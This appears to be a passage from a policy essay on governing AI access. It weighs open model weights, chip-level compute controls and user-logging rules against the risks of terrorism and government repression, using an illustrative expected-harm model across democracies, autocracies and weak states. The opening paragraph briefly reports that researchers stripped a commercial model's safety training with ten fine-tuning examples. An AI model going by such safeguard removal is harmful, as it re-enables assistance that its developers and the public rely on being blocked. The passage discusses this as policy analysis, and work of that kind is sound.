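Repressive governments can use open models too. OpenAI could close accounts apparently linked to Chinese surveillance projects, but the developer of an open model cannot cut off a ministry that runs its own copy. The model's refusals would not be much of an obstacle either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, and a ministry with the weights could do something similar without anyone's permission.

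How much a downloadable model adds to a government's power depends on what the government already has. China's government has capable developers at home, so it gains little from the download, while a Chinese dissident gains a tool that leaves no record with a company. A poorer autocracy with no AI industry may gain a great deal, because it already has the police and the telephone records, and the model gives it software to connect them. In that country, the release could help the government more than it helps dissidents.

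Nobody can recall published weights, so Zuckerberg's promise to adjust if biological harm appears would apply only to later models. A developer that delays release, by contrast, can still publish the weights next month.

A developer can also weaken a model before releasing it. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot measured the ability of *Kimi K3.1 Pro* to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it, though AISI's results suggest that plenty remained. Removing one dangerous skill and publishing the rest is still fairly consistent with the argument that wide distribution protects citizens from tyranny, because citizens do not need help with pathogens to read leaked files or challenge a tax bill.

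### Moving control to the chips

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights can make AI less safe if people have no supervised alternative, because they may turn to informal tools, smuggled chips or foreign providers without oversight. He cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

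These cases show that people evade controls, but not that evasion cancels the benefit, since a restriction may still stop many others. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He compares these limits to the 1990s, when governments restricted the export of strong encryption and failed to stop its spread. The comparison is only partly apt because, although model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, the largest models need expensive machines to run.

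He therefore wants to build the controls into the chips. Chips would produce a signed record of every large training run, and would lose some of their capability if they did not report regularly to an oversight body. The most capable models would run only on registered installations. Gomes says these rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but the last one would. Nobody could freely download and run a model tied to registered installations, so the most capable models would no longer be open in the sense Zuckerberg's argument requires.

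Gomes warns that governments could also use chip controls for repression, by monitoring legitimate research or denying computing power to opponents. He would require several parties to approve any shutdown, as with some nuclear weapons, and would give civil-society groups access to the records. These safeguards would help only if the parties were independent. If one government controlled all the required approvals, it could shut down an opposition newspaper's computers.

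Even well-designed chip controls would miss the smallest models. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warned that more efficient models would weaken any system that looks for large amounts of computing power. He cited a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. Models that run on a laptop are the most useful to citizens who fear surveillance, but a terrorist with little money could also use them, and neither the developer nor the state would know what either user asked.

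## How the answer depends on assumptions about states and private actors

How strict a control should be depends on how much it would change each risk, and the same control can have very different effects in different countries.

### When to tighten a control

Let *r* stand for the strictness of a control, starting at 0 for no control at all. The harm to expect in a year is then:

*expected harm(r) = p_T(r)·H_T + p_G(r)·H_G + C(r)*

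Here *p_T* is the yearly probability of a catastrophic terrorist attack and *H_T* is the harm it would do. The same quantities for lasting government repression are *p_G* and *H_G*. *C* covers the benefits people lose, such as research that a refusal delays. All the harms have to be in one unit, here deaths, so somebody must decide how many deaths are equivalent to a life without political freedom.

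Suppose that one step towards a stricter control lowers *p_T* by *a*, raises *p_G* by *b* and costs *c* in lost benefits. The step reduces total harm only if:

*a·H_T > b·H_G + c*

A legislature should therefore keep tightening access only while each further restriction prevents more harm from terrorism than it adds in government misuse and lost benefits. The totals *p_T·H_T* and *p_G·H_G* matter only indirectly, because a control that removes a tenth of a risk prevents more harm when the risk is large.

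If each further step prevents less harm and has greater drawbacks than the last, the legislature can stop at the first step whose benefits don't justify its drawbacks. Some controls don't follow this pattern. For example, screening DNA orders at half of all suppliers achieves little if attackers can turn to the other half, so the legislature would have to compare no screening with nearly complete screening.

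### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and leaves *C* aside. A country is considering a rule that developers must check users' identities and keep logs that the interior ministry can search. A catastrophic attack would kill a million people. Lasting repression would do as much harm as 20 million deaths, counting killings, imprisonment and lost freedom over 40 years.

The control would cut the yearly probability of an attack from 1.0% to 0.7%, which averts 3,000 expected deaths a year. But it would also raise the yearly probability of lasting repression from 0.10% to 0.12%, which adds expected harm equal to 4,000 deaths a year, so it would do more harm than good.

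Now suppose an independent body holds the logs, so the probability of repression rises by only 0.005 percentage points. The added harm falls to 1,000 expected deaths a year. Government misuse was the larger risk before the control, at 20,000 expected deaths a year compared with 10,000 for terrorism. The legislature should still adopt this version, because it reduces expected deaths from terrorism by much more than it increases those from government misuse.

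The result also changes if attacks can cause repression. Suppose that one attack in ten leads to lasting repression. Lowering the risk of attack by 0.3 percentage points then lowers the risk of repression by 0.03 points, while the original control, with the ministry holding the logs, still adds 0.02 points directly. The net drop of 0.01 points in the risk of repression averts 2,000 deaths, and the control averts 5,000 deaths in all, counting those from attacks.

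It is a strong assumption that one attack in ten would lead to repression. With a 1.0% chance of an attack, attacks would then account for the entire 0.10% risk of repression in the example. But the original control would break even at a rate of only one in 60.

Research on past attacks gives mixed support for such a link. Adam and Tsavou (2024), in *Assessing the effect of international terrorism on civil liberties*, studied many countries from 1972 to 2018 and found that democracies restricted civil liberties for one to eight years after an international attack. That is long for an emergency but much shorter than the 40 years in the example. Emergency powers may do more lasting damage. *Autocratization by Decree*, a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency, although leaders who already want more power may be more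 likely to declare one. No attack in either period killed close to a million people, so the reaction to an attack that did could be far more severe.

### Four kinds of state

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that misuse depends heavily on social conditions, including people's motives, their other resources and how others monitor and constrain them. Many of these conditions vary from country to country. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes the differences using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally strong. A state that is too strong suppresses society, and one that is too weak cannot protect anyone's rights. Advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor by improving state surveillance or by empowering groups that the state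 cannot control.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to place countries on this map. It puts Britain and the United States inside the corridor, China and Iran on the side where the state dominates, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo near the point where both state and society are weak.

**In a stable democracy**, courts and legislators can stop officials from abusing a control, so it adds little to the risk of repression. Shor, Baccini and colleagues (2017) provide some evidence for this in *Counterterrorist Legislation and Respect for Civil Liberties*. They examined whether freedom of expression, assembly, religion and movement declined in the year after a country passed a counter-terrorism law, using data on 142 countries from 1976 to 2009. They found no significant effect in the least repressive countries, such as Canada and Japan.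 The version of the control with independent logs would probably pass in such a country, though the study did not measure privacy, which logs threaten most directly.

The same control is much more dangerous in a democracy where the government is taking over the bodies that should restrain it. In moderately repressive countries, Shor and colleagues found that a new law raised the odds of moving to a worse score by between 58% and 126%, depending on the starting point. This group included Britain, Greece and Israel, so free elections alone do not put a country in the safest group. However, a second method, which separated short-term from long-term effects, found no effect of either kind, so the result is a reason for caution about such countries but not a reliable estimate of the danger.

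A country can also move between groups quickly. According to the *Democracy Report 2026* from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, legislative constraints on the American executive fell by a third in 2025, to their lowest point in over 100 years, while elections remained stable. If the logs in the example depended on Congress for protection, a legislator should now assume that they add more than 0.005 points to the risk. A refusal trained into a commercial model doesn't need that protection, so the case for it hardly changes.

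**In an autocracy**, repression already exists, so the control matters mainly because it may help the regime last longer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regime has a 4% chance of ending each year, and so can expect to last another 25 years. If the logs help the police find opposition organisers and cut that chance to 3%, the regime can expect to last 33 years. If the control also prevents 3,000 terrorism deaths a year, it saves about 100,000 lives over those 33 years. It still does more harm than good if each of the roughly eight extra years of the regime is worse than 12,000 deaths.

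In the most repressive countries, Shor and colleagues found signs that counter-terrorism laws were followed by less repression, but most of these results were not statistically significant. Adam and Tsavou also found more respect for civil liberties in autocracies two to ten years after an attack. Searchable logs could still do harm in these countries, because a regime that already arrests whomever it likes gains little from another law but may gain a great deal from knowing what people ask a chatbot.

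The ruler of an autocracy is unlikely to apply a rule that counts harm to his opponents, but foreign developers and the governments that regulate them might. They can keep refusing requests about pathogens in every country while storing no user records where the regime could seize them. This choice affects most of the world's population, since V-Dem estimates that 74% of people live in autocracies and 7% in liberal democracies, as reported by Democracy Without Borders.

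**In a state that cannot police its territory**, a law on AI access does little. Armed groups can run open models in areas they control, and a militia might get hold of a register kept in the capital. Both *a* and *b* could therefore be small, in which case the law's main effect would be to deprive honest users of AI's benefits.

The danger also spreads beyond the country's borders. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that fighters in conflict zones learn practical skills they could not get from an open model, such as using a weapon under real conditions and evading countermeasures. They note that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and that cartel operatives have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. However, the attacks had begun to grow before those reports, and so far fighters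 have spread human skill rather than knowledge of AI.

For a country with a weak state, the most useful controls are those that outsiders can enforce, such as screening by foreign DNA suppliers. Strengthening the police and courts might save more lives than restricting AI, since the state cannot protect people from ordinary weapons either. But if outsiders pay for a stronger police force, it may one day serve a worse government.

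### Which assumptions change the result

The table starts from the original control, with the ministry holding the logs, and changes one assumption at a time. The figures are invented and are in deaths per year or their equivalent.

| Assumption | Harm averted | Harm added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3,000 | 4,000 | Fails |
| Twice as many willing attackers | 6,000 | 4,000 | Passes |
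| Better defences halve the deaths in an attack | 1,500 | 4,000 | Fails |
| Repression lasts 20 years instead of 40 | 3,000 | 2,000 | Passes |
| Harm counts for 2% less with each year of delay | 3,000 | 2,700 | Passes |
| One attack in 1,000 kills everyone | 27,000 | 4,000 | Passes |

**The number of willing attackers.** The original control would break even if there were a third more attackers. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology was hard to use, and that many people and groups would attempt a catastrophe if it became widely available. CSIS's finding that most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in such weapons is evidence against this, though it is weaker evidence about lone individuals.

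The easier an attack is, the more the number of potential attackers matters. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a series of steps, and an actor may fail at any of them. When there are many steps, powerful actors are more likely to be responsible for an attack, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

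To see why, suppose that one state programme succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and that 10,000 individuals each succeed 10% of the time. If an attack takes *n* steps and everyone tries it once, the expected numbers of successes are:

*state: 0.9ⁿ; individuals: 10,000 × 0.1ⁿ*

With five steps, the state programme has an expected 0.59 successes and all the individuals together have 0.1. With three steps, the figures are 0.73 and 10. An AI model that reliably did two of the five steps would therefore make individuals the main danger, even if the number of willing attackers stayed the same. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits each actor most, so a control on that step is more useful than several controls on easy ones.

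Defences such as vaccines and better ventilation reduce the harm from terrorism, *H_T*, and so reduce the benefit of every control on users. Even the version with independent logs would fail if defences cut the deaths in an attack from a million to below about 333,000.

**The durability of repression.** In the example, repression does harm equal to 500,000 deaths a year for 40 years. The original control breaks even if repression lasts 30 years, so a legislator who expects it to end sooner should accept the control. Past dictatorships may be a poor guide to how long repression would last if AI ends rulers' need for the public's labour, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites the argument that this need helped make state institutions more inclusive.

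**The weight of future people.** Much of the harm from lasting repression would fall on people who are now children or not yet born. If harm counts for a fraction *d* less with each year of delay, 40 years of repression at *h* deaths a year come to:

*h × [1 − (1 + d)⁻⁴⁰] / d*

With *h* at 500,000 and *d* at 2%, the total falls from 20 million deaths to 13.7 million, and the control passes. With *d* at 1%, the total is 16.4 million and the control fails. Many philosophers think it is wrong to count people for less merely because they live later. A legislator who agrees will be stricter about anything that could make repression permanent.

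Giving future people full weight also strengthens the case for weighing terrorism more heavily if an attack could cause extinction. In the last row of the table, a one-in-1,000 chance that an attack kills all 8 billion people raises the average death toll from one million to nine million, even without counting future people.

### When a control outlasts the government that adopts it

A legislature that trusts the current government may adopt a control that later passes to a government it would not have trusted. The calculation should therefore cover every government likely to hold the control.

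Take the version with independent logs, which adds 0.005 points to the yearly risk of repression. Suppose that a future government could seize the logs, after which the control would add 0.05 points, and that this has a 3% chance of happening in any year and is never reversed. If *s* is the average share of the time that the logs stay independent, the average rise in risk is:

*s × 0.005 + (1 − s) × 0.05*

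Over 20 years, *s* is about 74%. The average rise is about 0.017 points, equal to 3,400 deaths a year, so a control that passes easily today fails over the full 20 years. Over five years, *s* is about 91% and the added harm is about 1,800 deaths a year, so the control passes. These figures favour a law that expires after five years over a permanent one.

An expiry date helps only if a bad government cannot simply renew the law. On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament gave Prime Minister Viktor Orbán the power to rule by decree indefinitely because of Covid-19. The V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding* uses this case to introduce research showing that leaders often keep emergency provisions after the situation improves. A legislature could require a two-thirds vote for renewal and have the independent body delete its logs when the law expires.

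A takeover is more likely in some countries than in others. In the V-Dem Institute's data, 41% of the world's people lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 9% in 2005. Yet most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, according to the institute's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*. Both can be true because the first figure counts people, and a few very large countries can account for many of them. Checks on power can also recover, and South Korea and Sri Lanka both improved significantly in the latest year of data. Assuming that a takeover is permanent is therefore too pessimistic for some countries.

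Even well-meant safeguards can become dangerous after a change of government. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which models how civilians could lose control of AI systems used for security, proposes rules to keep those systems obedient to lawful authority. It warns that the same rules could make the security forces more reliably obedient to an incumbent who already dominates other institutions. It recommends that every emergency control have a legal basis, an expiry date, proportionate limits and later accountability, but notes that these measures do not remove the danger in a state one faction has already captured.

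AI may also change enough to make the original control pointless. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects that a world that has adapted to advanced AI may need quite different rules, either broader or much lighter. If legislators cannot predict which, they have another reason to make controls expire.

### Objections to adding up the harms

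Readers may object that the numbers are invented. Nobody can observe a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% in the yearly risk of repression, since it would produce one extra case in 5,000 years. *Dark Speculation* (2025) quotes earlier researchers' warning that all the plausible ways AI could cause extreme harm are difficult to anticipate. Kempkey and colleagues decline to put numbers on one of the risks they study because the result would be falsely precise. They judge that conflict is likely to increase terrorists' chance of success, but stress that this judgment covers only the direction of the change, not its size.

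Asking experts only partly solves the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They rated risks within their own expertise, saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for power centralisation. The 95% confidence intervals (15.1–27.5% and 12.1–24.8%) overlap widely, so the survey does not establish which catastrophe is more likely. The categories also differ from terrorism and government misuse, because states build weapons too and companies can centralise power.

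The survey counted an event as a catastrophe if, for example, it killed more than a million people or caused authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from lock-in might be closer to that of more than 100 million deaths. If every weapons catastrophe killed one million people and every power catastrophe did as much harm as 100 million deaths, power centralisation would cause about 86 times as much expected harm as weapons. If both kinds of catastrophe were equally harmful, weapons would cause slightly more expected harm. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on a moral judgement about how bad lock-in is.

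The experts also estimated how much "pragmatic" measures would help, which is closer to what the rule for tightening requires. They thought such measures would cut the chance of a weapons catastrophe by nine percentage points, to 12%, and of a power catastrophe by seven, to 11%. But the survey did not specify the measures, so we can't tell from these figures whether any particular control would reduce both risks or reduce one while increasing the other.

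Invented numbers are more useful for finding the point at which a decision changes. The original control passes if lasting repression is less than 15 times as bad as a catastrophic attack, and the version with independent logs passes if the ratio is below 60. Two legislators who put the ratio at 20 and 50 disagree widely, but both should reject the original control and accept the version with logs. If one of them instead puts it at 10, they will disagree about the original control, and they need to argue about whether the ratio is above or below 15.

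Another objection concerns tiny probabilities of vast harm. Suppose an official claims that a register of AI users has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction, and that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future. The register would save 10 million expected lives, enough to justify almost any abuse. An opponent could reply that it has the same chance of creating an eternal dictatorship over the same people, so the result would depend on who imagined the more extreme outcome.

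If legislators ignore risks below some probability threshold, it would be better to add up related scenarios before applying it. Otherwise, an analyst could make a real risk disappear by dividing it up, such as by splitting a risk of one in 10,000 into 1,000 scenarios of one in 10 million each. It would also be better to count only scenarios with some evidence behind them, such as a laboratory trial or a record of officials misusing a similar database.

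The most serious objection, close to Waldron's argument about minorities, is that some rights should not be weighed against other harms at all. The formula would favour torturing one innocent person if doing so averted 1,001 deaths and caused harm equal to 1,000. According to Shor and colleagues, the writer and politician Michael Ignatieff holds that countries should never compromise core rights such as freedom from torture, but may restrict assembly, speech and some privacy when they face an existential threat.

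Legislators can build this into the method by first excluding every control that violates a core right and then comparing the rest. They would still have to agree on which rights are core. Someone who considers private conversation a core right will exclude searchable logs from the start, however many attacks the logs might prevent.

### Capping each risk separately

Instead of adding the harms together, a legislature could set a maximum for each risk and choose the least costly control that stays within both:

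*minimise C(r), subject to p_T(r) ≤ t and p_G(r) ≤ g*

Suppose the caps on yearly probability are 0.8% for a catastrophic attack and 0.11% for lasting repression. Doing nothing exceeds the cap on attacks, at 1.0%. The original control exceeds the cap on repression, at 0.12%. The version with independent logs meets both caps, at 0.7% for an attack and 0.105% for repression.

With caps, no one has to say how many deaths equal a life without freedom, and a large gain on one side cannot offset a disaster on the other. If lasting repression did harm equal to only 10 million deaths, the original control would pass if judged by the sum, but a legislature using these caps would still reject it.

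Someone still has to choose the caps, and no choice is neutral. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a very loose standard for an event that could kill a million people, yet the experts thought both AI-enabled weapons and power centralisation would exceed it even with pragmatic measures.

Caps can also lead to poor decisions near the limit. A control that cut the risk of an attack from 0.79% to 0.1% with almost no drawbacks would not count as an improvement, because 0.79% already meets the cap. If the legislature set the cap on attacks at 0.6%, none of the options in the example would comply. The legislature would have to find another measure, such as screening DNA orders, or admit that it could not meet the limit.

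Another weakness of a cap on the probability of government misuse is that a government may be measuring its own risk. Legislators could replace the probability with conditions that outsiders can check. For example, they might forbid any ministry to search user logs without a judge's approval, and forbid developers to publish the weights of a model that gives novices substantial help with pathogens. They could still use the sum to choose the control that does the most good among those that meet both conditions.
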